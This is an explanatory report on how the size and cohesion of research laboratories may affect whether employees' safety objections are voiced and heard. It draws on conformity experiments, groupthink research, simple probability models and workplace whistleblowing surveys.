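# Organisational size and internal safety dissent in research labs

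## What happens to an objection, and why size might matter

Dissent is a member's objection to a decision or practice of their organisation. In a research laboratory, the objection is often about safety. An engineer may believe that a test went worse than its summary suggests, or a scientist may believe that nobody should run an experiment. Laboratories that do risky work range from groups of a dozen people to companies and agencies that employ tens of thousands. Whether objections fare better in small laboratories or large ones is an open question. The answer could help founders decide how fast to hire and governments decide whether to put a dangerous project in one large institution or several small ones.

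A laboratory's size could either help or hinder someone who objects. In a small laboratory, the objector knows whoever makes the decision and can raise the matter the same afternoon, but must then keep working beside them, and may be the only person there who sees a problem. A large laboratory has more colleagues who might agree, and probably a hotline and a legal department, but the warning has to pass through several managers.

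The longest-running debate about size and disagreement concerns states. *Politics and democracy in microstates* (Veenendaal, 2013) traces it back to Plato, who put the ideal city at 5,040 heads of household, and to Aristotle, who thought citizens had to know one another's characters to choose officials well. In the 1780s, James Madison favoured large societies instead, arguing that in a small one a majority forms easily and can oppress whoever disagrees, while a large one contains too many interests for any one to dominate easily. A good part of this reasoning carries over to laboratories, though an employer can dismiss an engineer for disagreeing and a democratic government can't dismiss a citizen for voting the wrong way.

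### The stages an objection has to pass

An objection must get through several stages before it affects anything, and size may help at one of them and hurt at another.

1. Someone notices the risk.
2. That person raises it inside the organisation with someone who could act on it. The usual term for this is voice.
3. The people who will make the decision hear the objection, in a form that still resembles what the objector meant.
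4. The objector stays in post while the matter is open.
5. The deciders change the decision, or give the objector a reasoned answer.

At the last stage, a reasoned answer counts as success even if the objection is rejected, because the answer shows that the decision-makers considered the point. This standard is deliberately lenient, since objectors are sometimes wrong and a laboratory that stopped work at every objection would do no research.

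Noticing a fault depends on who has which information. A large organisation employs more specialists who could spot one, but it may also practise compartmentalisation, which means limiting each employee's information to what their own task requires. Two facts that would alarm anyone who knew both can then stay with different people for years. Staying in post matters because someone who has resigned or lost their job can still talk to a newspaper or a regulator, but cannot take part in internal meetings.

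Objections that fail at the second stage leave no trace. A laboratory with no recorded dissent may have had nothing worth objecting to, or it may have frightened everyone into silence, and an outsider cannot tell which from the record. Counts of known objections are therefore of little use for comparing organisations unless one also knows something about the people who kept quiet.

### Headcount, cohesion and decision group

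"Small" can refer to three things. Headcount is the number of people an organisation employs at a stated date. Cohesion is how strongly the members of a group are tied to one another by liking, shared purpose or pride in the group. The decision group is the people who take part in a given decision, and it is often tiny even in a very large organisation. The final recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, for example, came from four managers at a contractor that employed thousands. The three can vary independently. A regiment has a large headcount and strong cohesion, fifteen contractors who have never met in person have neither, and a company of any size may leave its most serious decisions to one founder.

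Whatever the lab's headcount, the size of the decision group also affects an objection's chance of success, in a direction that depends on the voting rule. Suppose an objection has a 30% chance of persuading each member, independently of the others. With a single decider, it succeeds 30% of the time. With four, it succeeds 76% of the time if any one member can stop the project, but less than 1% of the time if all four must agree to stop it.

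Some evidence from very small countries suggests that size is only partly related to how alike people are. In *Size and Democracy* (1973), the American political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte proposed that smaller units are more homogeneous. Anckar (1999), in *Homogeneity and Smallness*, tested this on the 43 states that then had fewer than a million inhabitants. Size made no consistent difference to ethnic or religious diversity. On an index of ethnic diversity that runs from 0 (everyone alike) towards 1, Tonga scored 0.02 and Djibouti 0.81, while among larger states Bangladesh scored 0.05 and Kenya 0.90. But the smaller states had less diversity of opinion, which Anckar measured by counting political parties in the states that allowed people to form them freely.

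Anckar's suggested explanation is that many microstates are islands, whose intimacy binds people together across ethnic lines. If that is right, closeness explains part of the effect that one might attribute to small size. However, a count of parties is a crude measure of what people think. It would miss disagreement that nobody dares to organise, which is the kind at issue in a laboratory.

### Does loyalty make people speak or keep quiet?

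The standard vocabulary for what unhappy members do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline. Exit is when a customer switches to a competitor or a member leaves, and voice is when members stay and agitate for change from within. In this report, exit for employees means leaving in response to a disagreement, with or without a public statement. Exit often undercuts voice without halting the decline, partly because the people who leave first may be the ones who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty slows exit, which gives voice time to work.

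Hirschman's scheme suggests how size might matter, though it does not settle whether a small organisation is better. One resignation from a laboratory of ten removes a tenth of the staff, and perhaps the only person who understands a particular instrument, so a threat to leave ought to have more influence there than in a laboratory of five thousand. But once the objector has left, the small laboratory may have no dissenters remaining. If members of small groups are more loyal, which is plausible but not guaranteed, they should stay longer and argue more.

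The sociologist Lewis Coser reached nearly the opposite conclusion about close groups. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), he developed the German sociologist Georg Simmel's idea that close ties make conflict fiercer when it does break out. In his account, people who see one another constantly and put their whole personality into the group have frequent occasions for hostility as well as affection. They suppress the hostility because acting on it feels dangerous to the relationship, and it accumulates. When a dispute erupts, it is about every earlier unvoiced grievance as well as the immediate issue, and the members fight intensely because they are so involved in the group.

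By contrast, a group that involves only part of its members' lives has many quarrels, but these divide members along different lines and stay limited to what Coser calls "the facts of the case". Someone who argues with a colleague over a budget may need that colleague's support on staffing a few days later.

Coser also argues in the conclusion that groups in continual struggle with an outside enemy tolerate only limited departures from unity, and that when conflict comes they split or force the dissenters out. A laboratory that believes it is in a race fits that description rather well, whatever its headcount. Coser further distinguishes disputes that leave a group's basic assumptions alone, which tend to help it adjust, from disputes over those assumptions, which threaten to break it up. "This valve needs another test" is the first kind of dispute, but "We should not be building this" attacks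 the reason the group exists, so one would expect a close group to take it much worse, even if the same person raises both objections from the same data.

Coser was also sceptical of what he called "safety-valve" institutions, which let people vent but leave the cause of the trouble in place. An anonymous question box at the monthly staff meeting could easily work like this. The objection gets through the second stage, perhaps even the third, and everybody feels somewhat better, but nobody answers the objection and the decision stands.

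Coser recalled decades later that his book grew out of a dissertation on a single chapter of Simmel's. It examines propositions and measures nothing, so it can explain how suppression could work but not how often it happens. Its argument is also about cohesion rather than size. By its reasoning, a large organisation that demands total commitment should suppress conflict just as a small one does. Hirschman and Coser together leave the effect of closeness in dispute, because the attachment that keeps an objector from resigning may also keep them from objecting. Irving Janis's later idea of groupthink, in which a close group puts agreement ahead of weighing alternatives, fits Coser's side.

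### Finding an ally

Headcount bears more directly on how easily a dissenter can find allies. Dahl and Tufte described a trade-off in which taking part is harder in a large society, because leaders are distant and one person's effort changes little, while dissent is harder in a small one. As Veenendaal summarises the argument, people in a small society who oppose the majority have more trouble finding allies and have fewer institutions to join that do not share the dominant view. Deviation is also easier to see there, and "sanctions are easy to apply" (Dahl and Tufte, quoted by Anckar). Dahl and Tufte expected conflicts between groups in small societies to be rarer, more personal and more explosive, which is close to what Coser said of close groups. Their data from Swedish and Dutch communities and Swiss cantons supported most of these expectations.

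Vermont towns still govern themselves partly through an annual meeting of residents. *Size and Conflict in Town Meeting Democracy*, an undergraduate thesis by Laliberte, reports an interview in which the political scientist Frank Bryan described wanting to argue against a neighbour at town meeting, then usually thinking better of it because the neighbour might one day have to help pull a tractor out of the mud. People in many small laboratories must have a similar reason to avoid arguing with colleagues whose help they may need later. Yet Bryan's own study of 1,435 town meetings, which the thesis also reports, found that a larger share of those present speak when the meeting is smaller. Speaking is not the same as objecting, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a simple view that people in small groups stay silent.

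A short calculation shows how strong the ally effect could be. Let N be the headcount and p the probability that any given colleague privately agrees with the objector. The chance that none of the other N − 1 people agrees is (1 − p)^(N − 1), so the chance of at least one ally is

1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1).

If each colleague agrees with probability p = 0.05, an objector has a 37% chance of having at least one ally in an organisation of 10, 92% in one of 50, and over 99% in one of 100. Growth from a hundred people to ten thousand therefore adds almost nothing to that chance.

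The formula assumes that colleagues form their opinions independently and that p does not change with size. Both assumptions are doubtful, especially the first. Founders hire friends, and friends of friends, who already share their view of what is dangerous. In the extreme case, where all the colleagues think alike and there is a 5% chance that they agree with the objector, the probability of an ally is 5% whatever the organisation's size. p also falls when people who share the doubt resign. If half of them have already left, reducing p to 0.025, the probability of an ally in an organisation of 50 drops from 92% to about 71%.

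The objector also has to find the ally. *Small Polities* (Anckar, 2009) quotes the other half of Madison's case for large republics, which is that even when many people in a large body share a motive, it is harder for them "to discover their own strength". Madison counted this as an advantage because he was thinking of oppressive majorities, but it is a drawback for frightened minorities. An objector in a company of five thousand may have 250 silent sympathisers and no idea who they are. If the objector dares to sound out only ten colleagues, the chance of finding a sympathiser is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, which is scarcely better than in the organisation of ten. A crowd may even make matters worse through the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when they know that others could.

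Small size does not always lead to majority dominance either. Anckar went on to test this in 41 microstates, dividing their history between 1972 and 2006 into 73 periods. In parliamentary systems with parties, a party counted as dominant if it held at least three quarters of the cabinet seats for at least four fifths of the time. Under this rule and similar ones for other systems, 42 of the 73 periods showed no dominance, and democratic countries showed none in the great majority of cases. Political rights seem to account for much of the variation among small states. Protection from dismissal might have a similar effect within an employer, though Anckar's data cannot show this.

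### Passing a warning upward

The case against large organisations rests mostly on the distance between the top and bottom of the hierarchy. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled how firms lose control as they add levels. Each level carries out only part of what the level above intended, and the losses multiply. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs offered a broader theory of how bureaus make decisions, in which control from the top also weakens with size. Williamson's model was static, but van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), let the quality of communication between levels change over time. They used a simulation to argue that loss of control is inevitable and irreversible in every hierarchy. They call this a conjecture, and a simulation can show only that it is plausible.

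The same multiplication applies to warnings passed up through management. If each layer passes a warning on with probability q, the warning gets through L layers with probability q^L. Fairly conscientious managers who aren't hiding anything might still pass on only sixteen of every twenty warnings (q = 0.8). A warning would then get through two layers 64% of the time and four layers 41% of the time.

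The formula treats a warning as either intact or lost, but real warnings are often softened on the way up, with "will fail" turned into "some concerns remain". It assumes the same q for every manager, though one who expects blame will surely forward fewer warnings. It also assumes a single route to the top. A hotline to the board reduces L to zero for anyone willing to use it, and sending the same warning up two independent four-layer chains raises its chance of arrival from 41% to 65%. The value of 0.8 for q is only an illustration. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm*, started from the observation that little was known about how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information upward.

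Cutting out the layers does not entirely remove the problem of scale, because the person at the top has limited hours. *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (Dahl, 1984), a lecture looking back on Dahl's work with Tufte, suggests multiplying the number of messages that citizens might reasonably send by the time each one takes. If every employee gets half an hour a year with the head of the laboratory, ten employees take up five hours and five thousand take up 2,500 hours, which is more than a full working year. A large organisation therefore has to filter messages and can choose only how it does so.

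Dahl also noted, however, that as political units grew from cities into nations, conflict multiplied and people came to accept it as a normal part of politics. If the same holds for employers, more warnings in a large organisation may fail to reach the people they are meant for, but the organisation may also treat raising one as less of a scandal.

### The two effects together

An objector is more likely to find an ally in a large organisation, but the objection must also pass through more layers of management. To see how these effects combine, suppose that every manager supervises eight people, the objector is at the bottom, one person at the top decides, and an objector without an ally says nothing. The last assumption is too strong, since people do speak up alone, but it simplifies the calculation. The chance that a warning is both voiced and delivered is then the probability of having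 an ally multiplied by q^L, where L is the number of managers between the objector and the person at the top.

| Headcount | Layers in between | p = 0.05, q = 0.8 | p = 0.3, q = 0.8 | p = 0.01, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 34% | 94% | 8% |
| 73 | 1 | 78% | 80% | 49% |
| 585 | 2 | 64% | 64% | 90% |
| 4,681 | 3 | 51% | 51% | 86% |
| 37,449 | 4 | 41% | 41% | 81% |

With the values used so far, the organisation of 73 does best and the smallest and largest do badly, but the ranking depends on those values. When nearly a third of colleagues can see the danger, the group of nine does better than every larger organisation. When only one in a hundred can see it and managers are very reliable, the group of nine almost always stays silent, and the organisation of 585 does best of the five.

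The answer therefore depends on how obvious the danger is and how honest the managers are, and headcount determines neither. Cohesion adds further uncertainty because it could raise or lower either one. Close colleagues may be more willing to admit private doubts to one another, or more anxious to hide them. A manager may pass a friend's warning up unchanged, or withhold it to protect the friend. The theory doesn't predict which of these will usually happen.

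## Experiments on conformity and groupthink

Psychologists have studied the effect of being outnumbered in the laboratory by having one person face a group that unanimously disagrees and counting how often that person gives way. They have studied the effect of closeness by giving close-knit and loosely connected groups the same problem and comparing their decisions.

### One person against a unanimous group

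In the classic conformity experiment, described in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and compared the lines on two cards. One card had a single vertical line. The other had three, one of which matched the first, while the other two differed from it by at least three quarters of an inch. The students called out their answers in the order in which they sat. Everyone agreed for two rounds, but in the third, all the students but one gave the same wrong answer, as the experimenter had coached them to do. The remaining student was the only real subject, and he sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others first. The coached students answered wrongly in 12 of the 18 rounds.

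People who match lines by length without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When a coached majority chose the wrong line, 123 subjects from three colleges gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave way, while some gave way in nearly every round. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that the usual presentation puts too little emphasis on the nearly two thirds of answers that were still correct.

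Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. Some who gave way had quickly decided they must be wrong, while others suspected the majority was wrong and went along anyway. Some of those who held out had come to believe the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. A laboratory would presumably want a junior engineer with an odd reading to do the same. All the subjects who gave way underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask employees whether they keep quiet.

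### How many opponents it takes

Asch also varied the number of opponents from one to fifteen. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) pooled 125 experiments that used the same line task. The last two columns of the table cover the experiments in which subjects answered aloud and face to face. The third column gives the average effect of the pressure, adjusted for differences such as sex and country. It is in standard deviations, which show how large the effect is compared with the ordinary spread between subjects.

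| Opponents | Wrong answers (Asch) | Average effect (Bond) | Experiments behind Bond's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | −0.17 | 2 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 0.44 | 1 |
| 3 | 31.8% | 0.86 | 25 |
| 4 | 35.1% | 0.68 | 16 |
| 5 | – | 1.12 | 5 |
| 6 | 35.2% | 0.58 | 6 |
| 7 | 37.1% | 0.95 | 7 |
| 8 | – | 1.19 | 18 |
| 9 | 35.1% | – | – |
| 15 | 31.2% | – | – |

In Asch's data, the pressure to conform is almost at its maximum with three opponents. Bond's averages for three to seven opponents vary without a clear trend. A straight line fitted to all the face-to-face results with two or more opponents slopes upwards, but ten extra opponents would add only a little over half a standard deviation.

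There is much less evidence for large majorities. Bond noticed that Asch reported his largest majority as 16 people in one paper and as 10 to 15 in a reprint of it a year later. No other experiment in Bond's collection used more than nine opponents. The plateau is therefore reasonably well supported up to about eight people, and beyond that it is mostly an extrapolation.

If the plateau holds in real meetings, four unanimous colleagues put about as much pressure on a lone objector as a much larger group would. A small organisation would then not protect objectors from this kind of pressure, and a large one would hardly add to it. Disagreeing with one person is much easier, so an objector may do better to approach colleagues one at a time before the meeting. However, Asch's single opponents were fellow students, so this finding may not apply to a manager with power over the objector's job.

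Bond found conformity effects of broadly similar size whether subjects answered publicly or privately. When they answered privately from separate booths, the effect grew faster with the number of opponents. Psychologists distinguish between conforming for fear of the group's disapproval and conforming because the group's answer seems to be evidence that one is mistaken. Answering in private should remove most of the fear, but people may still doubt their own judgment. An anonymous hotline might similarly protect employees from disapproval without reducing their self-doubt. However, only 15 of the 125 experiments used private answers, and some later studies found less conformity in private.

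### What one ally changes

Having a single ally affected conformity far more than the number of opponents did. When Asch gave the subject one partner who answered correctly, the error rate fell to roughly 9%, a quarter of its usual level.

Having a partner reduced subjects' errors even when the partner was wrong. In one variation, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and one coached student chose an even worse one, and subjects' errors again fell to 9%. When the lone dissenter's answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from breaking the majority's unanimity. A safety engineer who objects to a launch could benefit from a colleague who objects to it for a different reason, perhaps even a bad one.

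Large meetings are more likely to include someone who agrees with the objector, an advantage that the plateau in conformity does not reflect. But Asch's partners answered aloud, and a sympathiser who stayed silent would presumably not have helped.

Asch also tested the effect of losing an ally. With a correct partner for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, the subjects gave way about as often as people who had never had a partner. In another version, the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less sharply. By analogy, a colleague who retracts an objection would discourage the remaining objectors more than one who resigns. The analogy is loose, because the partner's departure expressed no disagreement and the experiment took place in one sitting.

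### Does the result hold up?

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern. They recruited 210 people on campus and analysed the answers of 202, each of whom had sat with five coached assistants. Subjects gave the wrong answer in 33% of the misleading rounds, close to Asch's figure. The error rate was 25% among a randomly chosen half of the sample who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. However, Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, found that conformity in American studies had declined since the 1950s.

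Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, whose answers can't be checked by looking. When the assistants said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the assistants said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Many safety judgements are more like these questions than like comparing lines on a card, because nobody can see whether a risk is acceptable.

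A franc is a small stake, and it isn't clear what a large one would do. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) in which 90 people had to identify figures they had seen, after two coached participants had answered wrongly. The researchers offered some of the 90 people $20 for scoring near the top. On an easy version of the task, the offer roughly halved conformity, to 15%. On a hard version it increased conformity, probably because people who badly want to be right but are unsure rely more on others. If this held for engineers, high stakes would encourage dissent about obvious faults and discourage it about ambiguous ones. But 90 people split across four conditions is a small sample for such a conclusion.

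Moral conviction seems to help people resist a majority. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists a study of 170 students discussing torture online. Those with stronger moral convictions about torture were better at resisting the majority, both publicly and privately. Someone who thinks a project is morally wrong may therefore be harder to sway than someone who thinks a measurement is inaccurate.

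Hardly any of this research concerns people who know one another well. Only 10 of Bond's 125 experiments used acquaintances or friends as the majority. Franzen and Mader used subjects who did not know the assistants, and they leave open whether pressure is stronger among friends or whether friends find dissent more acceptable. Capuano and Chekroun report a Bosnian replication in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to outsiders. But Bond cites an experiment in which people had less influence when the researcher introduced them as members of one discussion group than when the same number appeared as separate individuals. Four founders who always agree may likewise have less influence than four people who seem to have formed their opinions separately.

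### Janis's theory of groupthink

In Janis's theory of groupthink, the danger is the closeness of the group. He based the theory on American foreign-policy decisions that went badly, including the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Aldag and Fuller (1993) set out the full theory as a causal chain in *Beyond Fiasco*.

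1. The preconditions start with at least moderate cohesion, which is necessary but not sufficient. The danger rises if the group has little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, no methodical procedure and members of similar background and ideology. Stress adds to it, for instance when an outside threat looms and nobody hopes to find a better solution than the leader's.
2. The symptoms appear next. Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents, censor themselves, believe that everyone agrees and put pressure on anyone who doesn't. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group.
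3. The decision then suffers. The group considers too few aims and alternatives, searches poorly for information and reads it selectively. It doesn't re-examine the option it chose or the ones it rejected, and it makes no contingency plans.

Self-censorship would keep members from raising objections, and mindguards would keep any objections that were raised from reaching the decision-makers. To counter both, Janis recommended that leaders invite doubts and withhold their own preference at first, that outside experts challenge the members, and that the group meet again after reaching a preliminary agreement.

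### Do close groups decide worse?

In *Groupthink*, Callaway and Esser (1984) tested the theory of groupthink on undergraduates. They varied how cohesive each group was and whether it had an adequate decision procedure. In one task, groups ranked the items left after a fire at sea by their value for survival, and the researchers could compare these rankings with experts'. The first analysis found no significant effects. The researchers then re-sorted the groups into three levels by their members' own reports of cohesion. Groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst. The latter groups also tended to show little disagreement and a good deal of confidence.

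The result fits Janis's theory, but it is fragile. It appeared only after the re-sorting, and Aldag and Fuller note that it held for the survival task but not for a second problem about horse trading. Callaway and Esser thought the second problem was unsuitable because its one correct answer soon became obvious. Self-ratings also leave the direction of causation uncertain, since a group may feel close because it hardly argues.

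*Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen et al., 1994) pooled nine laboratory studies and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. However, cohesive groups made worse decisions when they also had directive leaders. Cohesion did more harm when it was based on members liking one another than when it was based on commitment to the task or pride in the group. This suggests that a research lab whose members believe in the work is at less risk than one whose members are friends, though in many small labs they are both.

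Mullen and colleagues also found that cohesion did more harm as groups became larger, which goes against the idea that closeness is a danger only in very small groups. However, these were all laboratory groups, so the finding concerns the number of people making a decision together, not the size of the organisation they work for.

Cohesion can also benefit groups. In *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, Mullen and Copper (1995) pooled 49 studies of general group performance, including studies of sports teams and other real groups. Cohesive groups performed slightly better, mainly because of commitment to the task, and the link was stronger in smaller groups. Studies that followed groups over time suggested that success increases cohesion more than the reverse. A young laboratory with a run of good results could therefore be growing more cohesive just as its members see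 less reason to doubt its decisions.

Self-censorship matters more than the quality of the final decision to someone deciding whether to object, and the experiments mostly contradict Janis's view that cohesive groups self-censor more. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink, three of which found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. In one of the three, Leana (1985) gave each student some facts that the others lacked, so that she could count what people held back. Students in groups that had already worked together shared more. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, according to members' own reports. Yet those groups made poor decisions when the experimenters threatened to show training classes a video of any bad performance, so people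 in a close group can apparently speak freely and still decide badly.

The reviewers disagree about whether cohesive groups discouraged dissent in an experiment by Moorhead and Montanari (1986). Esser writes that the cohesive groups discouraged it more, as Janis predicted, but Aldag and Fuller write that cohesion increased dissent. The confusion may come from a questionnaire scale that measured discouragement of dissent but was called "dissent".

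### Leaders and procedures

Experiments have linked groupthink to the leader's behaviour much more consistently than to cohesion. Flowers (1977) trained some student leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Groups whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and brought up more of the available facts, and it made no difference whether the members already knew one another. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution even though their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did.

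Aldag and Fuller object that this finding is true almost by definition, since a group whose leader closes off alternatives will naturally consider few. This is a fair criticism of counts of alternatives, but it applies less to the evidence that members withheld facts, because a leader can argue for an option without preventing anyone from mentioning a fact.

Studies of historical cases found similar results. Esser describes an analysis by Tetlock and colleagues (1992) of ten decisions, in which the striving for agreement was strongly linked to faults of structure and procedure but only weakly to cohesion. McCauley (1989) re-examined eight decisions, six with groupthink and two without. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not explain the difference. In a drug-trafficking trial, most of Janis's preconditions for groupthink were present, but the jurors worked methodically and showed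 no symptoms of it.

How close a group was is also hard to judge after the event, because the answer can depend on who is counted as part of the group. Raven (1974) mapped the relations among twelve people around President Nixon during the Watergate cover-up and concluded that they were bound more by loyalty to Nixon than by liking for one another. Janis replied that only five of the twelve had made the crucial decisions, and that those five got on well enough to count as close.

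### The dispute over the theory

Aldag and Fuller's main complaint is that most of the support for groupthink comes from case studies in which researchers start with a disaster and look back for symptoms. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad. Some of the symptoms, such as confidence in the decision and pressure to agree, also occur in groups that decide well. One analysis of the official report on the Challenger launch found twice as many statements for groupthink as against it, but none about how cohesive the group was. No study had tested the whole theory or produced results that all fit it.

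Esser defends groupthink by comparing it to a medical syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose without finding every symptom. He adds that laboratory tests of cohesion may have failed because the experimenters never made their subjects feel like a group. He concludes that it is too early to judge the theory and that its value so far lies in the ideas it has prompted. Esser co-wrote the 1984 experiment, so he was not a neutral reviewer, but he reports the experiment's weaknesses plainly.

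The second part of his defence is plausible, since telling strangers that they have compatible personalities is unlikely to make them as close as people who founded a company together. The syndrome argument is less convincing. It makes the theory very hard to refute, and Janis himself wrote in 1989 that practically all of the symptoms had to be present. The narrower claim, that a close group with a domineering leader and no proper procedure is likely to decide badly, has better support than the theory as a whole.

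Even that claim comes mostly from small groups of students, who typically worked on invented problems. None of them could lose a salary or a career by disagreeing, and most had no shared history to protect. Real stakes could make silence more common than in these experiments, or less common if the danger is plain enough. The experiments also covered only the people in the room, without layers of management, hotlines or retaliation, and none varied the size of an employer. Evidence on those factors has to come from people who noticed wrongdoing at work and either reported it or kept quiet.

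## Whistleblowing and silence in small and large workplaces

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Researchers mostly study it by asking employees whether they have seen misconduct at work and what they did about it. These accounts may be unreliable, since Asch's subjects were poor judges of how often they had gone along with the group. Whistleblowing also overlaps only partly with safety dissent. An engineer who thinks a safety margin is too thin may have no broken rule to report. A complaint about a manager's favouritism counts as whistleblowing even if nobody is in danger.

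### Reporting by headcount

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2022) compares American employees by the size of their employer. The Initiative, a non-profit association for people who run organisations' ethics programmes, surveyed 5,006 people online in August and September 2020. All of them worked at least 20 hours a week for a business, a charity or a government body. In the table, the reporting rates cover only people who had seen the misconduct in question, and the retaliation rate covers only people who had reported misconduct.

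| | Under 500 employees | 500 to 999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to compromise standards | 30% | 52% | 28% |
| Saw misconduct of any kind | 54% | 71% | 55% |
| Reported at least some of it | 87% | 93% | 80% |
| Saw a health or safety violation | 22% | 35% | 23% |
| Reported the health or safety violation | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Perceived retaliation after reporting | 80% | 90% | 78% |
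| Employer has a written anti-retaliation policy | 42% | 58% | 66% |
| Employer has a confidential or anonymous channel | 67% | 74% | 84% |

Employees of medium-sized organisations reported misconduct most often, but they also saw the most misconduct and suffered the most retaliation. The clearest difference between small and large organisations is in the reporting of any misconduct, which was seven percentage points higher in small ones. Reporting of health and safety violations was also five points higher in small organisations, but that difference is not statistically significant.

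The rates for reporting any misconduct overstate how much is reported, because someone who saw several incidents and reported one of them counts as having reported. The share of all employees who saw misconduct of any kind and kept quiet was about 7% in small organisations, 5% in medium-sized ones and 11% in large ones. For health and safety violations, it was about 8%, 11% and 9%. Medium-sized organisations do worst on safety by this measure, despite their higher reporting rate, because their employees saw many more violations.

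Retaliation is harm done to a person for raising a concern. The most common forms in the survey were cold treatment from colleagues or a supervisor, unwelcome assignments, verbal abuse, exclusion from decisions and damage to property. These are the employees' own perceptions, and some of the treatment may have had other causes. The survey also missed anyone who had lost their job for reporting a concern and had not found another, because it covered only people who were currently employed.

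Large organisations were far more likely than small ones to have a written policy against retaliation, yet their employees perceived retaliation almost as often as those in small organisations. Such policies may do little, or retaliation in large organisations might have been worse without them.

Formal channels were similarly common but little used. In large organisations, 84% of employees had a confidential or anonymous way to report, but only 22% of those who reported misconduct used a hotline. About half told their supervisor. A hotline warning can bypass every layer of management, as assumed in the earlier calculation, but most people seem to prefer to tell someone they know.

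### Is there a dangerous size in the middle?

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative suggests that medium-sized organisations are in trouble because they are in transition. A small organisation can handle problems informally, since everybody knows whom to talk to. A large one has written standards, training and staff who receive complaints. A growing organisation reaches what the Initiative calls a "tipping point", where informal methods are no longer enough and formal ones are not yet working well. If this is right, a laboratory that grows from 100 people to 2,000 would be most vulnerable at some point during that growth.

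The idea is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it because the data are cross-sectional. They compare different organisations at one moment and do not follow any of them as they grew. A company with 700 employees in 2020 may have been that size for thirty years.

The medium-sized group also had a different mix of respondents. Managers or supervisors made up 38% of it, compared with 27% of the small-organisation group and 24% of the large one. Union contracts covered 42% of the medium-sized group, and 32% worked in technology, both about twice the share in either of the other groups. Managers probably see more misconduct than their staff do, and may find it easier to report. The Initiative compares the three groups without adjusting for these differences, so part of the peak in medium-sized organisations could reflect who answered.

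The data on formal programmes don't fit the explanation neatly either. Medium-sized organisations had more of these programmes than small ones did, including annual ethics training (70% against 53%), and their employees felt better prepared to deal with misconduct. If formal programmes reduce retaliation, it should have been less common in medium-sized organisations than in small ones, but it was more common. The Initiative could reply that programmes take time to work, or that growth brings pressures that outweigh them. Testing either reply would require knowing how fast each employer was growing and how old its programme was. The Initiative also offers tools for assessing such programmes, so it has an interest in concluding that growing companies need them.

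The breadth of the smallest category is a bigger problem for a research laboratory. It runs from two employees to 499, so it groups small start-ups with companies that have legal departments. An average of 87% could combine very low reporting in groups of ten with very high reporting in companies of 400, or the reverse. A laboratory may outgrow its informal habits at 50 people or at 150, and the survey could not detect a "tipping point" at either size.

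The comparison between small and large organisations is more trustworthy, because their respondents were fairly alike in seniority, union coverage and the share working in technology. It does not support the view that employees of organisations with fewer than 500 people are especially likely to keep quiet. The Initiative ran its survey again in 2023, and Melendez describes that edition as focusing on how an organisation's culture relates to its employees' conduct. The 2020 answers appear to be the most recent that anyone has sorted by headcount.

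### Complaints to outsiders

In older research, external whistleblowing seems to be more common in large organisations. Barnett (1992), in *A preliminary investigation of the relationship between selected organizational characteristics*, used a national survey of human resource executives from 240 American organisations. Executives of larger organisations perceived more employee complaints to outside bodies overall, and more to the federal agencies responsible for workplace safety and employment discrimination.

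A larger company can have more complaints in total but fewer per employee. If the average employee at a company of 10,000 complains to regulators half as often as the average employee at a company of 1,000, the larger company will still have five times as many complaints. Barnett also relied on executives' impressions, and a large personnel department may be better at keeping track of complaints.

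Among respondents to the 2020 survey who had reported misconduct to someone, 15% in large organisations had gone to a government or regulatory authority, compared with 19% in small organisations and 25% in medium-sized ones. The difference between small and large organisations is too slight to support a conclusion, but it doesn't suggest that employees of large organisations are more willing to report externally. Legal protection for external reporting can depend on the employer's size, which complicates any comparison.

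Executives of unionised organisations in Barnett's survey also perceived more external complaints, including more to the media. This is another reason to suspect that union members account for some of the high reporting in the medium-sized group.

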